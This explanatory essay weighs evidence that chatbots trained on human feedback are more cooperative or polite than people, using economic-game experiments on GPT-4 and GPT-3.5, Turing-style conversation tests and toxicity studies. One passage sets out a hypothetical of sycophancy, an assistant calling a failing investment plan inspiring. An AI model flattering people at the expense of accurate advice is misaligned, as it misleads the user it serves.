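# Why chatbots trained on human feedback seem more cooperative than people

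## What the claim says and how it has been tested

In February 2024, the computer scientist Qiaozhu Mei, the economist Matthew Jackson and two other researchers published a study of how two versions of OpenAI's chatbot, ChatGPT, fill in a personality questionnaire and play games about money. The newer version, which ran on GPT-4, mostly chose as people do. Where its choices differed from typical human ones, they were usually more cooperative and generous.

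The usual explanation is that companies have people rate a chatbot's answers and then train the program to produce more of the kind that scored well. People presumably like answers that are polite and accommodating. This seems to fit separate experiments in which a judge chats by text with unseen partners and has to pick out the human, since some judges treat good manners as the mark of a machine. But the 2024 study, the best-known source for the claim about cooperation, used games and questionnaires, not conversations. It offers no evidence about manners, so the two findings together don't show that chatbots are simply nicer than people.

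### The wording of the claim

Mei, Xie and colleagues published the study in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* as *A Turing test of whether AI chatbots are behaviorally similar to humans* (2024). Their preprint, *A Turing Test* (2023), says that when the chatbots differ from people, they tend to be more cooperative and altruistic than the median human. This claim applies only to cases where the chatbots and people differ. The median is also a modest standard, because it is the middle player when all players are ranked by generosity. A chatbot can give more than the median player even if a third of all players give more than the chatbot.

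Press offices and news sites kept these limits to varying degrees. The subtitle of Stanford School of Humanities and Sciences' *Study finds ChatGPT's latest bot behaves like humans, only better* describes GPT-4 as "diverging from average human behavior chiefly to be more cooperative", which is close to the original. The Santa Fe Institute, where Jackson is an external professor, also kept the condition. University of Michigan School of Information's headline, *ChatGPT acts more altruistically, cooperatively than humans* (2024), omits it. Scimex's headline, *Is ChatGPT a better person than you?*, turned a finding about sums of money into a question about character. PsyPost's *ChatGPT exhibits higher altruism and cooperativeness than the average human* did warn that other versions of ChatGPT might behave quite differently if their makers designed them to.

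Mei and his co-authors had given a similar warning. They tested two models from one company at one moment, and asked readers to treat the results as an illustration of a method, not as representative of chatbots in general. Jackson told Stanford's writers that it was unclear how stable the behaviour would be, or how the bots would act in other situations. This study alone is therefore not enough to support a claim about chatbots in general.

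### From language model to chatbot

GPT-4 is a language model, a program that has learned from a very large body of text to predict what comes next. Given the words "The capital of France is", it assigns a high probability to "Paris". It can write whole pages by repeatedly adding a word and predicting the next one.

A model with only this training is a base model. It continues text, so it does not necessarily answer a request. Given a request for a soup recipe, it may produce a recipe or more forum posts asking for one. To make an assistant, developers train the base model further on examples of requests with suitable answers, producing an instruction-tuned model. Many then add reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. Human raters compare answers, and a second model, the reward model, learns from their choices to predict how much raters would like any given answer. Further training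 makes the chatbot more likely to produce answers with high predicted ratings. If a chatbot acquires a preference for courtesy, it most likely does so during RLHF, though the example answers in the earlier step may also contribute.

What a chatbot writes also depends on its prompt, the text it receives before it replies. A persona prompt is a set of instructions about what character to play and how to write. Experimenters use prompts in both conversation tests and games, so every result applies to a specific model with a specific prompt.

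### Turing's imitation game

The "Turing test" in the 2024 title goes back to the British mathematician Alan Turing. In *Computing machinery and intelligence*, Turing (1950) wanted to replace the question of whether machines can think with a less ambiguous one, and he began with a game played by three people. A man and a woman sit apart from an interrogator, who knows them only as X and Y and must decide which is which. They type their answers to the interrogator, who therefore can't identify them by voice. The man tries to make the interrogator decide wrongly, and the woman tries to help the interrogator.

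Turing then put a machine in the man's place and asked whether the interrogator would be wrong as often as before. He called the players who answer the questions "witnesses", a term that researchers still use. He also predicted that in about fifty years, an average interrogator would have no more than a 70 per cent chance of identifying the players correctly after five minutes of questions.

Turing assumed that the machine's best strategy was to answer as a man naturally would, which does not require being helpful. In one of his sample exchanges, the interrogator asks for a sonnet on the Forth Bridge, and the witness declines, claiming never to have been able to write poetry. A present-day assistant would by default write the sonnet, and many interrogators would conclude from that alone that it was a machine.

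In the usual modern form of the test, a human and a machine both try to pass for human. Jones and Bergen (2026), in *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test*, ran it with undergraduates and with paid online participants, in these steps:

1. The interrogator sees two chat windows side by side, one connected to a person and the other to a program, and sends the first message in each.
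2. For five minutes (fifteen in a later repetition) the interrogator exchanges short texts with both witnesses. The program's replies arrive after a delay that depends on the length of the messages, as a typist's would.
3. The interrogator picks the witness who seems human, gives a degree of confidence and writes down a reason.

Some of the models in this experiment received little more than the instruction to convince the interrogator. Others received a persona prompt describing an introverted young person who uses slang, and models passed reliably only with that prompt.

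In a two-party version of the test, the interrogator talks to a single witness and decides whether it is human. *People cannot distinguish GPT-4 from a human in a Turing test* (2024) used this version, and only one of each interrogator's four conversations was with a person. Jones and Bergen think it is probably easier for the machine to pass. The interrogator has no person to compare the witness with, and can make the mistake of judging every witness to be human, or every witness to be a machine.

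The verdict depends on the interrogator's beliefs as well as the machine's behaviour. Jones and Bergen argue that a witness does well by matching what the interrogator expects of people, or by defying what the interrogator expects of machines. Some of their interrogators took ELIZA, a simple rule-based chatbot from the 1960s, for the human, and one explained, "I don't think AI would be so rude". That remark is good evidence about the reputation of chatbots, weaker evidence about how polite they are, and no evidence about whether they cooperate.

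### The behavioural Turing test

Mei and colleagues kept Turing's comparison between machine and human and dropped the conversation. They cast themselves as the interrogators and worked from records of choices. For the human side they had 19,719 people's answers to a standard personality questionnaire and the moves of 88,595 players, most of them college and high-school students, on a platform for classroom economics experiments. They gave each chatbot the same instructions that the people had received, and had it play every role in every game thirty times in separate sessions. Since nobody can pay a chatbot, they asked it how it would act. The games were:

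- **Dictator game.** One player divides a sum of money with another, who has no say.
- **Ultimatum game.** One player proposes a division, and the other can refuse it, in which case neither gets anything.
- **Trust game.** An investor sends part of a sum to a banker, the amount triples on the way, and the banker decides how much to send back.
- **Public goods game.** Four players each decide how much to pay into a common pot, and every player then receives half of the pot's total, whoever paid in.
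- **Prisoner's dilemma.** Two players choose at the same moment whether to cooperate or defect, over five rounds. Each gains by defecting, though both do better if both cooperate.
- **Bomb risk game.** A player earns money for each box opened and loses everything on opening the box with the bomb. No other person has a stake in it, so it measures only appetite for risk.

The test is a calculation. For a given game and role, the researchers draw one chatbot move and one human move at random and check which is more common among people. The more common move counts as the more human one, and equally common moves count as a tie. After many repetitions, they compare the chatbot's record with that of randomly drawn humans put through the same procedure. By this standard, the GPT-4 version passed overall and the older version, GPT-3.5-Turbo, failed.

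A pass means that a chatbot's moves are common among people. Suppose that 60 of every 100 people defect in some game and 40 cooperate. A program that always defects will tie in 60 of 100 comparisons and win the other 40, while one that always cooperates will tie in 40 and lose 60. The cooperative program looks less human here only because it cooperates more than most people do. If most people cooperated, a program that always defected would lose in the same way. A chatbot can pass on its average over all games and still be unusually cooperative in one of them.

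A pass also does not mean that the chatbot is as varied as people are. Mei and colleagues note that a program that always made the most common human move would win or tie every time under their rule, although an interrogator who knew the program's habits exactly could pick it out every time. They also caution that the chatbot's spread of moves comes from one subject playing repeatedly, while the human spread comes from tens of thousands of different people.

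The games give researchers a number for a chatbot's behavior that they can compare with the numbers for people, without a judge's expectations influencing the comparison. In the University of Michigan School of Information interview, Mei presented the games as a way to look past what models "say" to how they make decisions. That distinction is less sharp than Mei suggested, because a chatbot's move in a game is also predicted text written in reply to a prompt, and the chatbot loses nothing by being generous.

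### Six notions behind one word

"Cooperative" and "nice" cover at least six things, and the two kinds of test pick them up unevenly.

| Notion | Meaning | What could detect it |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperation | Choosing the action that raises the joint payoff when another action would pay the chooser more | Behavioural test: prisoner's dilemma, public goods game |
| Altruism | Giving up one's own payoff to raise someone else's | Behavioural test: dictator game, banker's role in the trust game |
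| Politeness | A manner of speaking that avoids offence and shows regard for the other person | Conversation test, through the transcripts and the judges' stated reasons |
| Agreeableness | A personality trait that covers warmth, trust and consideration | The questionnaire in a behavioural test |
| Sycophancy | Telling people what they want to hear at the expense of accuracy or good advice | Neither test reliably; it takes questions where the experimenter knows the sound answer |
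| Obedience to instructions | Doing something because the prompt asks for it | Behavioural test, if the experimenter repeats the game under different prompts |

Cooperation and altruism overlap but are not the same. In a public goods game where each dollar contributed pays 50 cents to each of four players, the group receives two dollars and the contributor loses 50 cents. Contributing is cooperative, and it is also altruistic if the contributor expects nothing in return. In the dictator game, a generous gift is altruistic, but it doesn't raise the players' joint payoff because it only moves money from one player to another.

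In a single round of the prisoner's dilemma, two cooperators might earn 3 each, two defectors 1 each, and a lone defector 5 while the other player gets 0. Defecting pays more whatever the partner does, so a player who cooperates gives up some earnings. Over five rounds, cooperating early may not be a sacrifice, because it may lead the partner to cooperate later, so even a player who cares only about their own total can open by cooperating.

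A player in the single round could write to her partner that it has been a pleasure, wish him luck, and then defect, which gives her 5 and him nothing. Another player could open with an insult and then cooperate. Judged by their moves, the first is selfish and the second is cooperative, but someone who read only the messages would probably rank them the other way round. Jackson gave the Stanford School of Humanities and Sciences the everyday example of an official who very politely says that she cannot help. He thought the ChatGPT bot would more likely do the reverse and cooperate without much of a smile.

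GPT-4 scored higher on the agreeableness questionnaire than only 32.4 per cent of the human respondents, although its moves in the games were more generous than most people's. The researchers treat the trait and the behaviour as distinct. The questionnaire score also reflects only which statements about itself a chatbot endorses, and a chatbot with either a high or a low score could be warm or curt in conversation. The study therefore doesn't support the claim that chatbots are "more agreeable than people", since it found the opposite on its only measure called agreeableness.

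Sycophancy is easy to confuse with politeness because the two often occur together. Suppose a man tells an assistant that he will put his retirement savings into a cousin's restaurant, and shows it accounts in which the restaurant's income does not cover the rent. If the assistant calls the plan bold and inspiring, it is being both polite and sycophantic. It could be just as polite, and far more useful to him, by acknowledging the work he has done and then pointing out that the income does not cover the rent. An interrogator in a conversation test might notice fawning, but usually has no way to check whether praise is deserved. The games do not test for sycophancy, because no player asks for an opinion.

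Obedience can look like any of the other five. If the prompt for a prisoner's dilemma includes the sentence "You value teamwork and always cooperate", the chatbot's cooperation shows only that it follows prompts. Experimenters can test for this by changing the instruction and seeing whether the choice changes too. Mei and colleagues did some of this with GPT-4 in the ultimatum game. When told to play as a mathematician, it was usually willing to accept as little as $1 of the $100. When told to play as a legislator, it usually demanded at least $50. They describe such prompts as altering the chatbot's default role as a helpful assistant, which implies that the runs without an added role were not neutral either. Part of what looks like a cooperative disposition could therefore come from the assistant role.

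### What the evidence has to answer

The 2024 study shows that two models made more cooperative choices than the median player under one set of instructions. That is a reason to test whether the difference is real and general, but it doesn't establish either. If the difference is real, it would persist after rewording the game, changing the stakes and removing any hint in the prompt about how to behave. If it is general, it would appear in other companies' models and in later OpenAI models, when compared with people who are not mostly students.

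Even if chatbots were more cooperative than people in every setting, that would not show that feedback training is the cause, because chatbots differ from people in many other ways. A chatbot was trained on a great deal of text about fairness, quite possibly including accounts of these very games, and it loses nothing by being generous. A decisive test would compare the same model before and after feedback training, in the same games and under the same prompt. It would have to record the model's choices separately from how it talks, since training could change how it talks without changing its choices.

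## Cooperation in economic games

Mei and colleagues' study, published in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* on 22 February 2024, tested the March 2023 versions of OpenAI's GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 in these games. Its results apply to those versions, and later models differ a good deal in how often they cooperate. In a supplement to the study, Ma, Shi and colleagues (2024), including three of the original researchers, tested five families of chatbots in similar games.

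The human data cover 108,314 people across the questionnaire and the games. The game records come from classes held between 2015 and 2023 in 59 countries. The chatbot played each role in thirty unpaid sessions. Before each game, it received the standard instruction that it was a helpful assistant, then the rules and a request for one concrete choice. Some replies contained no usable choice, and the researchers discarded these or asked again. In the games about dividing money, about 1 per cent of GPT-4's replies and 13 per cent of GPT-3.5's were unusable.

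### Dividing $100

In the dictator game, a player divides $100 with someone who must accept the result. The player can get nothing back for giving, so this game is the most direct measure of altruism in the set. Many people give nothing, which is the selfish choice. Human players gave about $26 on average, while GPT-3.5 gave about $35. GPT-3.5's gifts ranged from $20 to $80, and the most common was $30. GPT-4 gave exactly $50 in every session, and words such as "fair" and "equal" stood out in its replies.

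The ultimatum game is similar, except that the other player can refuse the offer, which leaves both with nothing. A responder who cares only about money accepts any offer, even $1, and a proposer who expects this offers $1. But fewer than a fifth of human responders would take $1, so a proposer who wants money has to offer much more.

As proposer, GPT-4 again offered $50 every time. That offer would earn it $46 on average against randomly drawn human responders, while human proposers averaged less than $34. The researchers calculated that offering half was almost exactly the most profitable choice for a selfish proposer against these people. So although an equal split costs a dictator $50, it is not evidence of altruism in this game. GPT-3.5 offered about $45 on average, some $10 more than it gave as dictator. People also offer more when the other side can refuse.

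As responder, GPT-4 had to name the lowest amount it would accept. Its answers fell into two groups, one at $1 and a smaller one at $50. The researchers treat this role as a measure of fairness and spite because turning down a low offer hurts both players. A willingness to accept $1 could reflect greed or simple arithmetic, since $1 is better than nothing, or generosity, since it lets the proposer keep the other $99.

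### Trust and the common pot

An investor in the trust game starts with $100, and any money he sends to the banker triples before it arrives. A selfish banker returns nothing, so an investor who expects a selfish banker sends nothing.

GPT-4 most often invested $50 and apparently never more. The payoffs in the paper imply average investments of about $46 for GPT-4, $44 for people and $36 for GPT-3.5. A figure caption in the paper incorrectly states that both chatbots invested more than people. GPT-3.5 invested less, and GPT-4 only slightly more. People's investments tended towards the extremes, and some people invested the full $100. The researchers also tested the subscription version of ChatGPT on the web, which they describe as otherwise similar to GPT-4. It showed less trust than people did, investing only about $20 on average and most often $10.

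The chatbots differed from people much more in the banker's role. When the investor sends $50, the banker holds $150. GPT-4 usually returned $100, the original $50 plus half of the profit, and otherwise tended to return $75, half of the total. It averaged about $89, compared with $59 for people. GPT-3.5 averaged $112.50 and sometimes returned the whole $150. When the investor sent the full $100, GPT-4 returned a smaller share, usually $150 of the $300 instead of the $200 its earlier rule would have given.

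In the public goods game, each of the four players has $20 and chooses how much to put in a common pot, which is doubled and split equally. Each dollar contributed brings the group $2 but leaves the contributor 50 cents worse off, so the selfish choice is to contribute nothing. If all four contribute everything, each finishes with $40, but a player who contributes nothing while the other three contribute everything finishes with $50.

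Both chatbots most often contributed half of their $20. Average contributions, calculated from the paper's payoffs, were about $9 for people, $10.30 for GPT-4 and $11.20 for GPT-3.5. The gap between people and chatbots is modest, and the newer model, GPT-4, was less cooperative than GPT-3.5. Many people contributed nothing, gave nothing as dictators or returned nothing as bankers, but neither chatbot ever did. These selfish people lower the human average, which explains part of the gap, and the typical generous person may be as generous as GPT-4.

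GPT-4 most often chose the halfway point as dictator, proposer, investor and contributor. It also most often opened 50 of the 100 boxes in the bomb risk game, where no other player gains anything. A player who opens *k* boxes in that game wins *k* points with a probability of (100 − *k*) in 100, so opening 50 gives the best average result. In about 14 per cent of its first tries, however, GPT-4 opened 99, the most that the rules allow. A program that tended to choose the middle of the range would produce much the same numbers in all five roles without any leaning towards fairness, so these results do not separate the two explanations. The banker's role is more informative because GPT-4 usually returned more than half, and the prisoner's dilemma is more informative still because it has no middle option.

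### The prisoner's dilemma

The classroom version of this game uses two cards, "push" for cooperating and "pull" for defecting. If both players push, each gets $400. If both pull, each gets $300. If only one pulls, that player gets $700 and the other gets nothing.

Pushing always costs the player $300. The player gets $400 instead of $700 if the partner also pushes, and nothing instead of $300 if the partner pulls. In a single round, a selfish player would therefore pull, whatever they expect the partner to do. But each push gives the partner $400 more, so it raises the joint total by $100.

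GPT-4 cooperated in the first round 91.7 per cent of the time, GPT-3.5 76.7 per cent and people 45.1 per cent. In a separate series of thirty five-round games per model, GPT-4 cooperated in the first round of 29 and GPT-3.5 in 21, so the rates vary by several points between runs but the order stays the same. Against partners who cooperate as often as these people did, cooperating earns an average of about $180 in imaginary money and defecting about $480, so GPT-4 usually chose the option with the much lower expected payoff.

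A player may cooperate in the first round out of self-interest, to encourage later cooperation, so how it responds to its partner's move also matters. When the partner cooperated in the first round, GPT-4 repeated its own first move in the second. When the partner defected, every GPT-4 session that had cooperated switched to defection. This looks like tit-for-tat, the strategy of copying the partner's last move. GPT-3.5 and people showed the same pattern less strongly.

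In the five-round series, the partner defected in the first two rounds. A tit-for-tat player would have defected again in the third, but GPT-4 returned to cooperation in 25 of its 30 sessions, and GPT-3.5 did so in 14. The partner then cooperated in the third and fourth rounds, and each model cooperated in the same number of sessions in the fifth round as in the third. If GPT-4 treated the fifth round as the last, those 25 sessions are better evidence of a cooperative tendency than its opening moves are, because cooperating in the last round cannot lead to later cooperation.

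To compare the games, Mei and colleagues calculated what each kind of player and its partner, a randomly drawn human, would earn. The table gives the averages in dollars, with the player's payoff before the partner's. The public goods figures are gains on top of the original $20.

| Role | People | GPT-4 | GPT-3.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dictator | 74.1 / 25.7 | 50.0 / 50.0 | 64.8 / 35.2 |
| Ultimatum, proposer | 33.5 / 35.2 | 46.0 / 46.0 | 35.1 / 32.8 |
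| Ultimatum, responder | 35.2 / 33.5 | 37.6 / 39.6 | 38.3 / 36.8 |
| Trust, investor | 111.3 / 76.0 | 108.0 / 84.1 | 104.6 / 68.0 |
| Trust, banker (after a $50 investment) | 90.8 / 109.2 | 60.8 / 139.2 | 37.5 / 162.5 |
| Public goods | 9.0 / 9.0 | 8.4 / 9.7 | 8.0 / 10.1 |
| Prisoner's dilemma, first round | 345.1 / 345.1 | 205.5 / 531.3 | 250.5 / 471.3 |

In all seven roles, GPT-4 left its partner better off than a human player would have. It earned less for itself in every role except the two in the ultimatum game. GPT-3.5's results were mixed, since its partners did worse than a human's partners when it was proposer or investor. The claim that chatbots were more generous than people therefore holds in every role only for GPT-4.

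### Passing the test and losing the prisoner's dilemma

The study's version of the Turing test compares two moves, and the one more common among people wins. Across all roles, GPT-4 won 45.2 per cent of comparisons, lost 31.3 per cent and tied the rest. A randomly drawn human won 39.5 per cent and lost the same share, so GPT-4 passed. GPT-3.5 failed, winning 30.0 per cent and losing 45.3 per cent.

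The average hides large differences. GPT-4's equal offer in the ultimatum game never lost a comparison, because half was also the commonest human offer. As an investor it lost 65.2 per cent of the time, since people go to extremes and it stayed in the middle. In the prisoner's dilemma it won only 3.8 per cent and lost 50.3 per cent. Those figures follow directly from the cooperation rates:

- GPT-4 wins when it defects and the human cooperates, which happens in 8.3 per cent of 45.1 per cent of cases, or 3.8 per cent.
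- It loses when it cooperates and the human defects, which happens in 91.7 per cent of 54.9 per cent of cases, or 50.3 per cent.
- All other cases are ties, because both players made the same move.

The more often GPT-4 cooperated in this game, the less human it looked, so the cooperation in the headline finding counted against it in the test, which it still passed overall.

The rule also lets a chatbot pass even if its behaviour varies much less than people's. In the dictator game GPT-4 always gave half the money, $50, as did about 21 in 100 people. Under the study's rule GPT-4 won 45.6 per cent of these comparisons and lost 33.9 per cent, so it passed comfortably. But an interrogator who knew that GPT-4 always gives half would identify it with certainty in the roughly 79 of 100 pairs where the human gave a different amount. In the other 21 both gifts would be $50 and the interrogator would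 have to guess, so they would be right about 90 per cent of the time overall.

Mei and colleagues mention this alternative in a footnote and set it aside because Turing's interrogator has no record of the machine's past behaviour. That is a fair reading of Turing. But a pass then shows only that each single choice is ordinary by human standards, which is a much weaker result than showing that the chatbot could replace a group of human players in an experiment.

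### Preferences fitted to the choices

Besides comparing choices one game at a time, the researchers looked for a single formula that would account for all of them. Economists call this a revealed-preference analysis: they look at what someone chooses and work out what that person would have to value for the choices to make sense. The simplest formula in the paper is

value = *b* × own payoff + (1 − *b*) × partner's payoff.

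The weight *b* lies between 0 and 1. A player with *b* = 1 cares only about his own money, and one with *b* = 0 cares only about his partner's. A player with *b* = 0.5 cares equally about both, so he tries to maximise the total.

To find the weight *b*, the researchers try different values and calculate which move would score highest against human partners under each. They then square the proportion by which each actual move falls short of that best score. They choose the *b* with the smallest average squared shortfall over all the games, which was 0.5 for both chatbots and 0.6 for people.

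In a $100 dictator game, a player who keeps *x* dollars leaves the partner 100 − *x*. With *b* = 0.5, the value is half of *x* plus half of 100 − *x*, which is 50 for every possible *x*. A player with this formula is therefore indifferent between all splits, from keeping everything to giving everything away. GPT-4's equal splits fit the formula perfectly, but so do the choices of the person in the data who gave the least.

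With *b* = 0.6 the value is 40 + 0.2*x*, which is highest when the player keeps all $100. A small change in the weight changes the prediction from "any split" to "give nothing". Neither prediction describes people well, as they gave about a quarter on average.

The paper's second formula handles this better. It takes the square root of each payoff before weighting and squares the result:

value = (*b* × √own payoff + (1 − *b*) × √partner's payoff)².

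Square roots make each additional dollar count for less, so a very lopsided division scores badly. The best split now satisfies *x* / (100 − *x*) = (*b* / (1 − *b*))². The player keeps $50 when *b* = 0.5 and about $69 when *b* = 0.6.

| Weight on own payoff | Linear formula | Square-root formula |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | Any split is equally good | Keep $50, give $50 |
| 0.6 | Keep $100, give nothing | Keep about $69, give about $31 |

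The square-root formula with equal weights predicts exactly what GPT-4 did. For people, a separate estimate from the dictator game alone gave a weight of about 0.66, which implies keeping about $79. Human players kept about $74 on average, but that average combines people who gave nothing with people who gave half, so the estimated weight may describe very few individual players.

The difference between the chatbots' weight of 0.5 and the human weight of 0.6 got more attention than it deserves. In the paper's chart for the linear formula, GPT-4's average error is 0.03 at both weights and GPT-3.5's is 0.05 at both, so the human weight fits the chatbots' choices nearly as well as their own. The human error is 0.05 at 0.5 and 0.04 at 0.6. The best-fitting weight also changes from game to game. In the ultimatum game it was *b* = 1, which is completely selfish, for both chatbots and people. For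 proposers, the main reason is that a fair offer is profitable in that game.

Mei and colleagues write that the chatbots act "as if" they were maximising an average of the two payoffs. A formula with roughly equal weights summarises these choices and is a reasonable first guess about similar games, but "as if" does not imply that GPT-4 calculates payoffs this way or wants its partner to do well. Economists use the same phrase about people for the same reason. The formula may not predict choices in other settings, and the ultimatum result shows that no single weight fits even all the games in the study.

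The formula also doesn't show whether training on human ratings made the models generous, and the experiment was not designed to test this. The researchers knew of no evidence that OpenAI had trained either model to behave in a particular way in such games. They describe training on human ratings but argue that it does not translate into a definite objective for a game about money, so they tried to infer one from the models' choices.

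### A disagreeable cooperator

The questionnaire results are inconsistent with the idea that chatbots are kind. The questionnaire has fifty statements, ten for each of five traits, and respondents rate each from 1 ("Disagree") to 5 ("Agree"). The table shows what percentage of the 19,719 human respondents each chatbot outscored.

| Trait | GPT-4 | GPT-3.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Extraversion | 53.4 | 49.4 |
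| Neuroticism | 41.3 | 45.4 |
| Agreeableness | 32.4 | 17.2 |
| Conscientiousness | 62.7 | 47.1 |
| Openness | 37.9 | 5.0 |

GPT-4 was within the normal human range on every trait, but more than two thirds of people scored at least as high on agreeableness. This is puzzling because the paper describes agreeable people as "cooperative".

Jackson drew a sound distinction for the Stanford School of Humanities and Sciences between an agreeable manner and cooperative behaviour, but it explains less than it seems to. Mei and colleagues note that personality traits predict people's behaviour to some degree, so a person who reports low agreeableness and then cooperates nine times out of ten would need some explaining. The same mismatch in a chatbot could have more mundane explanations, several of which the study's design does not rule out.

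In the games, the researchers told each chatbot that it was a helpful assistant. They left that instruction blank for the questionnaire, in which the chatbots described themselves. If the assistant role encourages generous choices, the chatbots had that encouragement only in the games.

The statements may also be poorly suited to a chatbot. GPT-4 failed to give a usable answer to agreeableness items 8.8 per cent of the time, about twice its average across the questionnaire, and the researchers repeated each item until they had thirty valid ratings. A chatbot that has learned to deny having feelings could rate itself low on warmth or sympathy for that reason alone, though this is a guess that Mei and colleagues did not test.

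The comparison groups differ as well. The questionnaire answers came from people who had taken an online personality test, and the game records came from a classroom platform, so "less agreeable than most people" and "more cooperative than most people" refer to different sets of people. The low score may still be correct, but these differences make it hard to compare with the choices in the games.

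The chatbot that scored higher on agreeableness was not consistently the more cooperative one either. GPT-4 scored higher than GPT-3.5 and cooperated more in the prisoner's dilemma, but GPT-3.5 contributed more to the common pot and returned more as a banker. Two models are too few to establish any relation between agreeableness and cooperation.

### Generous agents and lost variety

The researchers wrote that where the chatbots behaved differently from people, the difference was in a positive direction, which might suit chatbots to negotiation, dispute resolution, customer service and caregiving. Mei told the University of Michigan School of Information that the results were more optimistic than concerning.

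Generosity toward the other player is easier to accept in a mediator, who is supposed to care about both sides, than in a negotiator who represents one of them. In the first round of the prisoner's dilemma, GPT-4 averaged $205 for itself, while human players averaged $345. If it had been playing for a client, the client would have received $140 less than the human average and would probably not have considered that altruism. Because the money is imaginary, the game may not distinguish generosity with one's own money from generosity with someone else's.

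Mei and colleagues were more worried about variety, because GPT-4's choices were much more concentrated than those of the human population. One person asked thirty times might also repeat an answer, but a widely used chatbot may negotiate with millions of people. If everyone's assistant proposes an equal split, nobody drives a hard bargain or gives everything away. The researchers warn of a loss of diversity in personalities and strategies, especially in new settings and important decisions.

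Mei said this narrowness would matter in product design, policymaking and education, and wanted future models to represent the range of human preferences instead of an average person. The concern remains. *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (2026) reviews the literature and finds that language models reproduce human patterns in aggregate but become more deterministic as they become more capable.

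Juanjuan Meng, an economist at Peking University, wrote the journal's commentary on the study. In *AI emerges as the frontier in behavioral science* (2024), she treats the chatbots' distinct preferences as the start of a research field, "AI Behavioral Science", and calls for a broader set of behavioural tests and for ways to engineer how chatbots behave. The risks she lists for people who use these systems include algorithmic bias and cognitive decline, and the possible benefits include greater equality. Meng and all four of the study's authors later co-wrote Jackson, Mei and colleagues' *AI Behavioral Science* (2025) with fourteen others.

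## Politeness as a clue in conversation tests

Evidence about a chatbot's manners has to come from its conversations and other writing, not from games. Someone who says that politeness gives a chatbot away could mean any of three things:

- Chatbots are more polite than people.
- Judges believe that chatbots are more polite than people.
- Judges who take politeness as a sign of a machine are right more often.

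Researchers have to compare chatbots' writing with people's writing in the same setting to find out whether chatbots are more polite. Judges' reasons and mistakes are evidence of whether they believe chatbots are more polite, but only their accuracy can show whether that belief helps them tell chatbots from people. The belief could be true of chatbots in general and still mislead a judge who is talking to a chatbot instructed to swear.

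A clue's value depends on how common it is among people compared with machines. Suppose that 20 of every 100 people are rude in a short chat, but only 5 of every 100 chatbots. A judge who questions equal numbers of each and takes every rude witness for a human will be right in 80 per cent of those cases. Politeness is a much weaker clue here, because 80 of the people and 95 of the chatbots are polite. A judge who takes every polite witness for a machine will be right in only 54 per cent of those cases. If the chatbots are then instructed so that 20 in 100 are rude, neither clue will help the judge tell them from people.

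### Toxicity in social media replies

The most direct comparison of human and machine writing comes from social media, not from a conversation test. For *Computational Turing Test Reveals Systematic Differences Between Human and AI Language* (2025), Pagan, Törnberg and colleagues had nine open models, which anyone can download, write one-sentence replies to real posts on X, Bluesky and the Reddit forum r/politics. Each prompt asked the model to imitate a particular user and included a description of that user's interests and style, which ChatGPT had written from the user's earlier replies. The researchers then trained a program to tell the models' replies from human ones. It was right at least 85 per cent of the time for every model on every platform, compared with 50 per cent for guessing.

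To learn what distinguished the models' text from people's, the researchers trained a second program on features that a reader can interpret, such as word count, number of emojis and a toxicity score (a separate program's estimate of how abusive a text is). Toxicity was among the most useful features for nearly all the models on all three platforms.

"Useful" here means that the score helps to separate the two kinds of reply, whichever is more abusive. Pagan and colleagues do not state which one is. Stephen Downes, who runs a website about learning, quotes an article on the study which says that the models' toxicity scores were consistently lower than those of the human replies on all three platforms. This evidence is second-hand, but it matches what one would expect.

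The study shows that the models insult people less, but that is only part of being polite. A curt reply such as "No. Read the bill" would presumably get a low toxicity score, as would a warm note of thanks. Pagan and colleagues also counted words in 194 categories and found that the models differed from people in words for positive emotion, affection and optimism. Those categories are closer to politeness, but again the researchers don't give the direction of the difference.

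The finding also depends on which people the chatbots are compared with. Downes points out that it may not apply much outside forums where casual negativity is common. A chatbot can be less abusive than the users of a political forum without being especially polite.

Four of the nine models were base models, which were generally harder to detect than the instruction-tuned ones. Pagan and colleagues suggest that training a model as an assistant gives its writing a regular style that looks more like a machine's. The cleanest comparison is between the base and instruction-tuned versions of Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from Meta, because the two Mistral models also differ in version number and most of the other instruction-tuned models had no base version in the study. Toxicity helped identify nearly all nine models, which must include some of the base models, so training as an assistant can't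 be the whole reason for the difference in toxicity.

The researchers also tried to make the models harder to detect. Adding ten of the user's own replies to the prompt helped, as did adding relevant earlier posts, but even with the most successful methods, the program still identified 70 to 80 per cent of replies correctly. On X and Reddit, toxicity became more important relative to other features. This suggests that the models imitated people's hashtags and emojis more easily than their toxicity, though the gap in toxicity may not have grown, since a feature also rises in such a ranking when the other differences shrink.

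### Polite and rude players in *Human or Not?*

The largest body of evidence on what judges believe comes from an online guessing game. *Human or Not?* (Jannai, Meron and colleagues, 2023) reports that the game, which the Israeli company AI21 Labs opened to the public, attracted more than 1.5 million players in a month. Each player chatted with an unseen partner for two minutes and then guessed whether it was a person or a bot. Messages were limited to 100 characters, and each side usually sent four or five. Players guessed correctly in 68 per cent of all games, including 73 per cent of those with a person and 60 per cent of those with a bot.

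Some players took politeness as a sign of a machine and made provocative comments to see whether their partner would turn aggressive. The researchers searched about 270,000 conversations for very polite players and 470,000 for rude or vulgar ones. The table compares the resulting guesses with the average for the same kind of partner.

| Who was guessing, and about whom | Correct (%) | Average (%) |
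|---|---|---|
| Any player, about a very polite person | 69.2 | 73 |
| Any player, about a rude person | 86.7 | 73 |
| Any player, about a vulgar bot | 52.1 | 60 |
| Very polite player, about a person | 80.9 | 73 |
| Very polite player, about a bot | 52.2 | 60 |
| Rude player, about a person | 76.2 | 73 |
| Rude player, about a bot | 63.6 | 60 |

Players mistook rude people for bots 13.3 per cent of the time, about half the usual rate of 27 per cent. Politeness had a smaller effect, raising the rate to 30.8 per cent. Jannai and colleagues conclude that players were biased towards taking polite people for machines, and I think the figures support this. But players seem to have believed more strongly that a rude partner was human. That makes sense if most people are reasonably polite to strangers, because a player then learns very little from a polite message.

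Players recognised very polite people as human less often than people who talked like a chatbot. They still recognised partners who used phrases such as "As an AI language model", often as a joke or a deliberate trick, as human 75.3 per cent of the time.

Rudeness itself may not have convinced the partners. They also recognised players as human 85.1 per cent of the time when those players made requests that chatbots usually refuse, such as asking for help with something illegal, and such requests can be polite. Perhaps players were looking for anything that an AI company would not allow its product to write, and swearing was the easiest example.

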